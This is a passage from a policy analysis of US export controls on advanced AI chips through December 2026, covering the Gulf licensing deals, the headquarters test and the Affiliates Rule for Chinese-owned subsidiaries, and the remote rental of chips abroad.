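Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security advisor. Fewer agencies take part than in an ordinary license application, which the Defense and Energy departments can also review. The criteria are US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record, and they give the secretary broad discretion. BIS also announced that it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and gave no reason for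 singling it out.

To keep their exemption, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply to BIS again. The rule does not define what would make G42 a US company. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another reported option was setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment.

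BIS justified the UAE's new status partly on export control grounds. It has an officer stationed in the country and considers the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. It also cited Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) called the chips a reward for backing the war. Wartime help is a normal reason to favor an ally, but it is weak evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from diversion.

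### What the two countries had received by December 2026

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. The embassy's account does not include the number of chips.

In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised 200 megawatts of the campus in 2026. G42's data center company finished the two buildings meant to provide that capacity in early December 2026 and began testing them before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This is close to the original schedule, but 200 megawatts is well short of the 500 that the embassy later advertised for 2026 and only 4% of the planned campus. At Heim's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, it is enough for 100,000 chips.

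The rest of the campus may differ considerably from the May 2025 plan. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, as a target. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, writes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE is now planning a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan. More sites would make the chips harder to destroy but would give US officials more places to inspect.

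Humain had AMD chips in service for customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Its Nvidia project was further behind. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi* (Hancock, 2026) reports that on the day of the November 2025 approvals, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2026, it announced a plan to install about 27,000, less than 5% of that number, in phases starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed US customer was to get 50 of the project's 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

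### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The administration also started two programs for a wider range of countries. Neither one changes who needs a license.

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of AI products for a particular country or region. Each package has to include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, which officials together call the "American AI technology stack". The government can offer the packages it selects help such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support. Trump's order requires every proposal to comply with US export controls, so a chip in one of these packages needs the same license it would need outside the program.

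In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an agreement among governments to make the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, less dependent on China. The first to sign its declaration were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The UAE signed in January 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. By August there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) listed the members in June, and Saudi Arabia was not among them.

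*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay by Bean that otherwise defends the group, notes that critics have called it non-binding and unfocused. Membership has made no visible difference for chip buyers. BIS did not mention Pax Silica when it relaxed the controls on the UAE, and in November 2026 it imposed a new license requirement on Singapore, a founding member. Canada has not joined, yet its companies can buy chips without a license. Membership could begin to matter if G42's monitoring system is extended to other members, as Helberg has suggested.

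### The same order in Japan, India and the Gulf

Suppose that in December 2026, companies in four countries each want 35,000 GB300s for a data center in their own country. All four companies are locally owned, and none plans to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

| Country | Under the January 2025 rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | No license, but the buyer signs a certificate | No license |
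| India | License; the order is larger than the country's quota | No license |
| UAE | Same as India | License, unless the buyer is on BIS's approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | Same as India | License |

Japan is a treaty ally, and its companies would have had easy access under either system. India is not a treaty ally but has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI. When BIS abandoned the January rule, Indian companies went from a strict quota to no limit, and India did not have to promise any monitoring or investment in return. The UAE has promised both and has been in A:5 since July 2026, but most of its companies still need a license.

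The United States has bargained hardest where an existing license requirement gave it leverage. There may be good reasons to worry more about the Gulf than about India, including G42's past business with Chinese companies. But the country groups were not designed to measure that risk, and BIS has not published a comparison of the two.

The UAE requirement also depends on where the chips go. BIS applies its headquarters test only to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, so an Emirati company that is not on the approved list could buy the same 35,000 chips for a data center in France without a license. This is realistic, since G42 already has computing facilities in France, according to Middle East AI News.

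### Whether the deals bought influence

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for the deals. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), he describes the approvals as part of a strategy of "Compute Diplomacy". He has argued elsewhere that Gulf data centers built with American technology would help the United States spread its AI through the Middle East, Africa and South Asia faster than China can spread its own.

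G42's concessions during the Biden administration support the idea that access to chips can change a company's behavior. For example, G42 cut its business ties with Chinese companies in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. But the concessions came before the 2025 agreement, so they are better evidence for license requirements in general than for the new deals.

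The new deals added the monitoring system and the promises of investment. The January rule would also have required substantial security from validated companies, and its conditions were public. G42's real-time monitoring goes further than the rule's requirements if it works as described, but the descriptions so far come mainly from G42, the UAE government and Helberg, who all have an interest in the deal's success.

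The January rule would not have brought in any investment. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice its annual economic output, and its trade minister said in July 2026 that the investment was ahead of schedule. Emirati funds were already large investors there, so it is hard to know how much of this money they would have invested anyway.

### Secrecy and the charge of favoritism

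A timeline by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee lists the end of the AI Diffusion Rule among US decisions favorable to the UAE. Ending the rule is weak evidence of favoritism, because BIS dropped the quotas for every middle-tier country at once. The later decisions to license G42, exempt it by name and promise MGX favorable treatment are stronger evidence, because they benefited particular companies.

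At the February 2026 hearing, Democrats also raised the sale of 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. The buyer was a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. The sale came shortly before Trump returned to office, months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the sale and the approvals were connected, and said the United States wanted to export AI chips in any case. The Next Web notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

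Helberg's answer is plausible, because the administration has also approved chips for Humain and loosened controls elsewhere, but it does not explain why G42 got its exemption on these terms. Licenses are confidential and the criteria for the approved list are broad, so outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was based on security, money or wartime loyalty. Published quotas would have been cruder, but rival companies could have seen whether BIS was following its own rule.

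The secrecy also hurts the Gulf companies, because they cannot be sure what would satisfy the next official who reviews their access. Data centers take years to build and pay off, while G42's exemption lasted only nine months. The short term gives the United States leverage over G42, but it also makes the campus harder to finance. Selling a majority stake to American owners might solve that problem. It would also remove the April 2027 deadline, so US officials would then have to rely much more on the monitoring system to find out who was using the chips.

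## Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China

As written, the headquarters test requires a license for controlled AI chips in every country except the United States if the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese. A Chinese company therefore needs a license to put the chips in France, while an Emirati company can put them there without one, even if it would need a license in Abu Dhabi. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California can buy the same chips for use there without an export license because the chips don't leave the country.

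From May 2025 to May 2026, companies in the chip trade were unsure whether BIS was still enforcing this test for the most powerful chips. By one estimate, hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in that time.

### How the test moved from one section of the EAR to another

The October 2022 chip controls applied to shipments to China, so a company in Shenzhen could still buy H100s through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS closed this route with the October 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17, 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the headquarters test among the rule's measures against circumvention.

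BIS first put the test in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR as an "end-user control", a license requirement that depends on who the buyer is. The control covered chips in 3A090.a and 3A090.b and computers containing them, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In April 2024, BIS also added companies with Chinese parents to the paragraph that limits the use of license exceptions for advanced chips (BIS, 2024). After that, a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could not use an exception that was closed to its parent.

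The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to send 3A090.a chips to any country, which made a separate requirement for Chinese subsidiaries redundant. BIS therefore took these chips out of § 744.23(a) and relied on the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. This worked as long as BIS enforced the worldwide requirement, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Any resulting gap affected only 3A090.a chips, because the weaker 3A090.b chips had stayed in § 744.23.

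Companies had been asking whether BIS still enforced the 2023 license requirement for 3A090.a chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries where no license was otherwise needed. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, published on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did. BIS explained that the headquarters test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that it had stopped enforcing only what that rule had added.

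Some readers were unsure whether the notice covered finished servers as well as chips, because its key passage referred to ".a" items. BIS answered in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, that the guidance covered every controlled product containing a 3A090.a chip.

### The same order in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Suppose a Shenzhen cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia wants to buy a thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its own data center there. Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, fall under 3A090.a. Malaysia was not in any of the country groups for which exports of these chips needed a license. Before November 2026, the sale could have needed a license only under the headquarters test.

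| Date of the order | Where the EAR required a license | Could the seller ship without one? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | § 744.23(a)(3) | No |
| December 2025 | § 742.6, under a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce | Disputed |
| June 2026 | § 742.6, as BIS had just confirmed | No |

BIS would probably have denied a license application on any of these dates, given its presumption of denial. The subsidiary's only realistic option was to find a seller who thought no license was necessary.

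In December 2025, the regulations contained a clear license requirement, but nothing in BIS's May 2025 announcement showed that it still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

Nvidia may have been in a different position from other sellers. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which an Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. If this was an is-informed letter, it bound Nvidia regardless of what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. But many Nvidia chips reach their users through server makers and distributors, which the letter would not have bound.

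By December 2026 the order needed a license on two grounds, because BIS had added Malaysia itself to the list of countries in November.

### Whether the requirement ever lapsed

A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements "have been in place since 2023". But Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, wrote on the day of the guidance that BIS had to issue it because it had decided not to enforce certain controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). In his view, that decision had let Chinese companies set up subsidiaries in friendlier countries, buy the chips there and use them remotely.

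Reuters reported that before BIS acted, an unsigned, undated paper had been circulating in Washington with a similar argument and a warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Bloomberg then reported that Trump administration officials were arguing about whether their policy had left a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

BIS has the better legal argument. Declining to enforce a regulation does not repeal it, and § 742.6 required a license for these sales throughout the year. The same paragraph contained the license requirement for direct sales to China. If the May 2025 announcement had suspended the whole paragraph, sellers could have shipped Blackwell chips directly to China without a license, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

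McGuire has a stronger case about what sellers could have understood at the time. The only requirement left for the strongest chips was a central part of the rule that BIS had told its staff not to enforce. BIS could have prevented the confusion with one more sentence in May 2025, but it didn't write that sentence until a year later. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, accepts BIS's reading but says that the non-enforcement announcement had created real uncertainty.

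The answer matters most to companies that sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries during that year. If BIS is right, they broke the law and could face civil penalties. The guidance offers them no amnesty and refers them to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure, in which a company reports its own violations in the hope of a lighter penalty. A seller that discloses largely concedes BIS's interpretation, but if it stays silent, it must hope that BIS won't find the sale or that it can persuade a judge it had no fair warning.

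### How many chips may have been shipped

The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips comes from one unnamed person in the chip supply chain, who spoke to Reuters. Tom's Hardware credits the figure to a source who talked to the South China Morning Post, but newspapers often carry Reuters stories, so this is probably the same person and should not count as a second estimate.

The number would be large for a route that depended on sellers taking a legal risk. Even 200,000 chips would be almost six times the 35,000 that the Commerce Department licensed to G42 in November 2025. If Nvidia complied with its letter, most of the chips would have had to come from other sellers. That is possible, given how many companies build and resell servers, but many of them would have had to decide that they didn't need a license.

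Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence for that explanation, because American cloud companies were also building data centers there and their orders would appear in the same trade statistics. Customs records don't usually show the buyer's ultimate parent. The seller's records might, and any self-disclosures to BIS would, but neither is public.

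It is therefore reasonable to believe that some overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies bought advanced chips in this period, and that people in the industry thought the numbers were large. "Hundreds of thousands" is one person's guess, and the true figure could be far lower.

### Chips already in data centers

"Until further notice", the BIS guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise follow the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips that have already been delivered.

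Without this allowance, the guidance could have put people other than the original sellers at legal risk. The EAR forbid anyone to use, store or service an item they know was exported illegally. If BIS was right that the sales needed licenses, a technician repairing a server in Malaysia and the operator running it could both have been breaking the law.

The allowance does not mention selling the chips or transferring them to another company, so the Malaysian subsidiary could not have relied on it to pass its servers to a sister company. It also does not cover new exports. The subsidiary could have had a broken server repaired, but bringing in a new Blackwell chip as a replacement would presumably have required a license.

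The result is rather generous to companies that moved quickly. A Chinese subsidiary that received its chips in April 2026 could keep using them, while one that placed the same order in June would almost certainly have been refused. BIS may have had little choice, because it had contributed to the confusion and shutting down data centers would also have hurt customers who had nothing to do with the purchase.

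Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain. Trade lawyers and industry insiders told Liu that the guidance's practical effect could be much smaller than the political reaction suggested, since it was closer to a clarification than a new restriction. If BIS's account is correct, the requirement was already two and a half years old when Beijing protested.

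### Subsidiaries that order chips from TSMC

A company can also design its own AI chip and pay TSMC to manufacture it. McGuire argued that the guidance left this route open, because chip factories no longer had to run the extra checks that would keep them from making chips for Chinese shell companies.

BIS introduced those checks in January 2025, in a separate rule on due diligence by chip manufacturers. The rule requires a manufacturer to presume that certain advanced chips are 3A090.a chips for data centers, unless BIS has approved the designer or the manufacturer can show otherwise. BIS put the burden on the manufacturer because a designer can easily lie about what a chip is for.

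The presumption determines only how the chip is classified, and whether TSMC needs a license still depends on the chip's destination and recipient. While BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement only for sales to Chinese-owned buyers, TSMC could apparently have treated a design as a 3A090.a chip and still delivered it to a Singapore company without a license. The headquarters test would apply if the company's parent was in China, but shell companies are used to hide that kind of ownership.

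McGuire was describing a weakness in the rules, and neither Tolomia nor Tom's Hardware identifies a subsidiary that used it. Tom's Hardware also notes that TSMC is reportedly sold out of its most advanced production through 2028, so a new customer would have had trouble placing a large order. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS later tightened the presumption in the November 2026 rule, partly on the basis of where a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

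### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test applies only to advanced chips and products containing them. A Chinese company abroad can freely buy many other goods, from factory equipment to ordinary electronics, unless BIS has put the company on the Entity List.

BIS used to apply each listing only to the company named and to branches that were not legally separate from it. If a listed company in Shenzhen set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, the subsidiary could buy goods that its parent could not, until BIS discovered it and listed it too. BIS often had to publish additional rules to list such subsidiaries, and their owners could then create more.

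In September 2025, BIS tried to end this with its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29. If companies on the Entity List together owned at least 50% of a foreign company, the same restrictions automatically applied to that company, even if it was not listed itself. The rule also covered companies at least half owned by firms on a separate list of military end users, or by certain people and companies under US sanctions.

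BIS borrowed the 50% threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. Many exporters already paid for databases that trace ownership, so BIS expected the new rule to be easier to follow than one with a different threshold. BIS also asked for comments on whether 50% was too high.

Sellers could no longer rely on searching the government's lists for a customer's name and had to find out who owned the customer. They were strictly liable, even if they overlooked a hidden owner. If a seller knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but could not determine how much, it had to resolve the question, find a license exception or apply for a license. According to BIS (2025), the agency generally presumes that it will deny license applications for companies on the Entity List.

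The rule's main weakness is that it is based on ownership rather than control. A listed company could own 49% of a subsidiary and choose most of its directors without reaching the ownership threshold. BIS told sellers to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping boards only as a red flag.

The rule could also apply to companies that posed little risk. Such a company could ask the Entity List committee, which includes BIS and other agencies, to exclude it. The committee adds companies to the list by majority vote but can change an entry only by unanimous vote, so one agency could have blocked the exclusion.

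### An example with two listed owners

BIS illustrates the calculation with two companies on the Entity List. Company A needs a license for everything covered by the EAR, and BIS presumes denial. Company B needs a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides case by case. A owns 35% of Company C, which is not on the list, and B owns 15%:

35% + 15% = 50%

C is therefore subject to Entity List restrictions, even though neither listed company owns a majority. The stricter terms apply, so a seller has to treat C as if it were A. This would be true even if A owned 15% and B owned 35%. If B sold one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49% and the automatic restrictions would no longer apply.

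Now suppose C owns half of Company D. D is also restricted, because C is restricted and BIS therefore counts C's entire stake in D. BIS does not multiply the percentages down the chain, which would give A an indirect share of 17.5% (half of 35%) and B 7.5%, or 25% in total.

A different ownership structure gives the opposite result. If A owned 49% of C, C had no other listed owners, and C owned all of D, neither C nor D would be restricted. A's indirect share of D would be 49%, almost twice the combined listed share in BIS's example. An owner could therefore avoid the rule by keeping its stake in the first company just under 50%.

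### The suspension and the deadline of November 2026

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On November 10, 2025, BIS suspended it for a year through *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Under that notice, the whole rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless BIS extended the suspension.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9, 2026, keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until January 10, 2027. The rule was therefore still not in force in early December 2026, and sellers could again treat a legally separate subsidiary as unrestricted unless BIS had listed it by name.

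The extension notice gives no reason for the decision, but the timing suggests a link to trade negotiations. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects it with the US-China trade truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended, for the same two months, its suspension of an April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use goods to 16 American organizations. China's Commerce Ministry attributed that extension to an agreement reached in trade talks with the United States.

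In September 2025, BIS called the rule necessary to protect national security. The risk it described, that listed companies would buy through unlisted subsidiaries, remained six weeks later. A government may reasonably accept that risk for a trade truce, but it is then treating the rule partly as something to bargain with. Exporters also have to prepare for a rule that could return with two months' notice or less.

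BIS estimated that the first suspension would spare exporters about 245 license applications. That seems low for a rule covering every majority-owned affiliate of every company on the list. Many sellers would probably have dropped a sale rather than apply for a license they expected BIS to refuse.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for other goods. A Malaysian subsidiary wholly owned by a listed company in Shenzhen still fails the headquarters test, so it needs a license for Blackwell chips. The rule would make the most difference for joint ventures like Company C, which may have two large Chinese shareholders but no parent company in China.

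### A Singapore company with Chinese founders and investors

Suppose the founders of an AI company are Chinese citizens who moved to Singapore, set up its headquarters there and raised money from investors in China. The founders' citizenship matters for deemed exports but not for the headquarters test.

The result depends on who owns a company's shares. In each case below, the company is actually managed from Singapore, and "listed" means on the Entity List.

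| Owners of the Singapore company | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
| Founders 60%; several unlisted Chinese funds 40% | No license | No restriction |
| Unlisted Beijing company 60%; founders 40% | License | No restriction |
| One listed Chinese company 30%; founders 70% | No license | Red flag |
| Two listed Chinese companies, 30% and 20%; founders 50% | Probably no license | Entity List restrictions |

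With the first set of owners, the company passes both tests although all its owners are Chinese. The second company needs a license because its parent is in Beijing, even if BIS has never accused the parent of anything. In the last case, no single Chinese company owns a majority, so it is doubtful that the Singapore company has an "ultimate parent" in China. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters in this case.

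Neither the May 2026 guidance nor the June answers define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent", so it is not always clear where a company has its headquarters. If a company is registered in Singapore and its chief executive works from a small office there, but its finance department and 300 engineers are in Beijing, BIS could argue that its real headquarters is still in Beijing. A seller that relied only on the Singapore registration would be taking a risk, particularly if it had noticed that everyone it dealt with was in China.

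The same problem arises if the founders hold their shares through a Cayman Islands company with no staff. That company would formally be the parent, but BIS might look at where its directors make decisions. A clear definition would help honest sellers, but buyers could also use it to arrange their affairs so that they pass.

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for advanced chips in Singapore unless the buyer or its parent is headquartered in the United States, so all four versions of the company need one there. Their ownership still matters if the chips are going somewhere else. For a data center in Tokyo serving only Japanese customers, the company with a Beijing parent would need a license to buy Blackwell chips, but the one owned by its founders and the Chinese funds would not.

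Sellers now have to investigate even the first company more closely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells exporters, chip manufacturers and data centers to check whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Such a check would reveal the Chinese funds' 40% stake. The stake alone would not require a license, but it would give the seller good reason to ask who would use the chips in Tokyo.

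## Chinese companies renting US chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips for a data center in Malaysia could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. The headquarters test depends on who acquires the chips, and renting computing power does not count as acquiring them.

### Why the rules for shipments missed rentals

If a start-up in Shenzhen trains a language model on chips rented in Malaysia, the servers stay there and only the start-up's code, training data and finished weights cross the border. The January 2025 control on model weights might have applied to a very large model, but BIS never enforced it.

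The start-up paid for computing power, which the EAR did not cover under the 2009 decision described in Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS could still control the delivery of the chips to the data center, but in practice a Malaysian or Indonesian buyer without a Chinese parent could get them without a license.

The start-up gets the same file of model weights as if it had owned the chips. It can copy the file to its computers in China and run the model on whatever hardware it has there, and nobody in Malaysia can take the weights back.

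### Where the law drew the line

If a Chinese start-up's subsidiary owned the Malaysian data center, it needed a US license to buy the chips, because the rules covered companies whose parent was headquartered in China. The violation would have been buying the chips without a license, since letting engineers in Shenzhen use them over a network was not a separate export. The subsidiary could have rented chips from an independent Malaysian company without a license.

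What a customer uses the chips for could also make a license necessary. Some of the older end-use rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. In May 2025, BIS warned that these rules could apply to selling chips to a foreign cloud provider if the seller knew the provider would use them to train AI models for such purposes on behalf of a Chinese company. A provider sees its customer's name, payments and volume of computing, but usually can't tell whether a language model is meant for customer service or for sorting intercepted messages unless the customer discloses it.

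A company that shipped Blackwell chips to an independent Malaysian cloud provider in early 2026 was relying on BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations. That was reasonable, and BIS confirmed the policy in its guidance of May 31, 2026, except for chips "for" companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau.

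The word "for" is ambiguous. If a cloud company orders servers that a single Chinese customer will use in full, the chips are arguably for that customer, even though it will never own them. But the EAR defines an end user as someone who both receives and ultimately uses an item, which suggests that the chips are not for a customer in Shenzhen that uses them without receiving them.

Most lawyers seem to have assumed that rental was legal. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, a July 2026 note from the law firm Freshfields, describes Washington's concern as countries such as China lawfully using advanced chips through the cloud. But Morrison Foerster warns that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely.

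BIS's description of the rule makes it harder to argue that all these rentals were already illegal. BIS calls the restrictions new and "a logical extension of existing controls", and it gave data centers already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a license. An agency would not normally need to extend controls to something they already covered. BIS could still have a case against particular deals, for example if the provider was secretly Chinese-owned or the seller knew about a weapons project.

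### ByteDance's plans in Malaysia and Indonesia

The best-documented arrangement involves ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, according to Reuters. Each system is a rack of 72 chips, so the total would be:

500 × 72 = 36,000 chips

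Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and the server builder Aivres would supply it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance would use the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to serve its customers worldwide, Reuters reported. The company already ran more than a dozen AI apps, according to The Decoder.

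Nvidia's published speeds for these systems give each chip a TPP of about 40,000. The whole cluster would then come to:

36,000 × 40,000 = 1.44 billion TPP

That equals about 91,000 H100s. It would have been 1.8 times Malaysia's three-year quota under the AI Diffusion Rule. It is about two-thirds of the computing power that the Commerce Department licensed to G42 in November 2025, after months of negotiation and with security conditions. If ByteDance ran the chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

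Nvidia maintained that ByteDance could legally use such a cluster as long as the builders followed US export controls. On the published facts, this was probably right. The headquarters test did not apply to Aolani's purchase if Aolani had no Chinese parent. BIS was not enforcing the requirement for Malaysia, and the rental itself was outside the EAR.

The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while an Aolani spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company was operating with about $100 million worth. Tom's Hardware notes that it was not completely clear who was paying. A lender might finance the purchase based on a long rental contract, which is common in this business. But if ByteDance paid for the servers in advance, the arrangement would look much more like ByteDance buying them in Aolani's name. Advance payment would not have made ByteDance the parent of Aolani,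 so the headquarters test might still not have applied, but it would have strengthened the argument that the chips were "for" ByteDance.

ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200 chips at a data center in Indonesia, about a fifth of the size of the Malaysian one. BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for either country, and a license would have been necessary only if the owner had a Chinese parent or the seller knew of a forbidden use. The March 2026 reports describe plans in both countries, so they are weak evidence of how much computing power ByteDance obtained.

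### Megaspeed

A third case shows how easily people confuse rental with smuggling. Megaspeed International, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US AI chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

McQue's article appeared three days before the November rule took effect. Selling remote access was not in itself an export violation at that time, so Megaspeed could have done what it was suspected of without breaking US law. To show that such a company had broken the law, investigators would need evidence of something more, such as a hidden Chinese parent or chips that had been moved from the data center to China.

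### Attempts to regulate rental through cloud providers

The US government first tried to find out who was renting the chips. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also covered foreign companies that resold American cloud services. It did not cover an independent provider like Aolani, which owns its servers, and it would not have stopped anyone from renting. It was still a proposal when the AI Diffusion Rule came out a year later.

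Members of Congress from both parties wanted to let BIS regulate the rental itself. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a country. BIS could then require licenses for remote access and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

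The bill would not itself ban or limit rental. Under the House version, the government would first have to determine that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing power needed a license.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Representative Mike Lawler brought it up under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). This procedure shortens debate and requires a two-thirds majority, so House leaders normally use it for bills with little opposition.

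Senators Dave McCormick (Republican) and Ron Wyden (Democrat) had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). In February, supporters pressed for a vote in ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), which argued that the gap in the rules on cloud access kept BIS from fully enforcing its controls. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields.

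It is unclear how much BIS needed the new law. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, points out that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. But in November 2026 BIS used its existing powers to restrict much of the foreign rental market, by requiring a license for chips that will serve large Chinese customers. That method depends on an export, reexport or transfer of the chips, so it would be hard to apply to chips that an American company installed in Virginia and never sent abroad, even if it rents them to a customer in Beijing. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over that rental.

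IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. Cloud companies sell computing power in many forms, from bare servers to services that train a customer's model. If the law covers only some of these, a customer may be able to get the same computation through one it doesn't cover.

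In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that wants to report a customer but is unsure it legally can. It would do little about a provider that prefers to keep the customer, and its sponsors aimed it at American cloud companies, so it would probably not have affected the Aolani deal.

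### What the January 2026 rule required for rentals inside China

BIS regulated chip rental in January 2026, but only in the rule that allowed case-by-case review of direct exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip had to fall within a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second and already be on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualified.

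Many of the likely buyers were cloud companies that would rent the chips out, so BIS asked who their customers would be. The exporter had to list every intended remote user in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, and any intended user elsewhere whose ultimate parent was in one of those places. If a Shanghai cloud company planned to rent H200s to a start-up in Beijing, that start-up's Singapore subsidiary and a bank in Kazakhstan, the exporter would have had to list the start-up and its subsidiary, but not the bank unless its ultimate parent was in one of the eight places.

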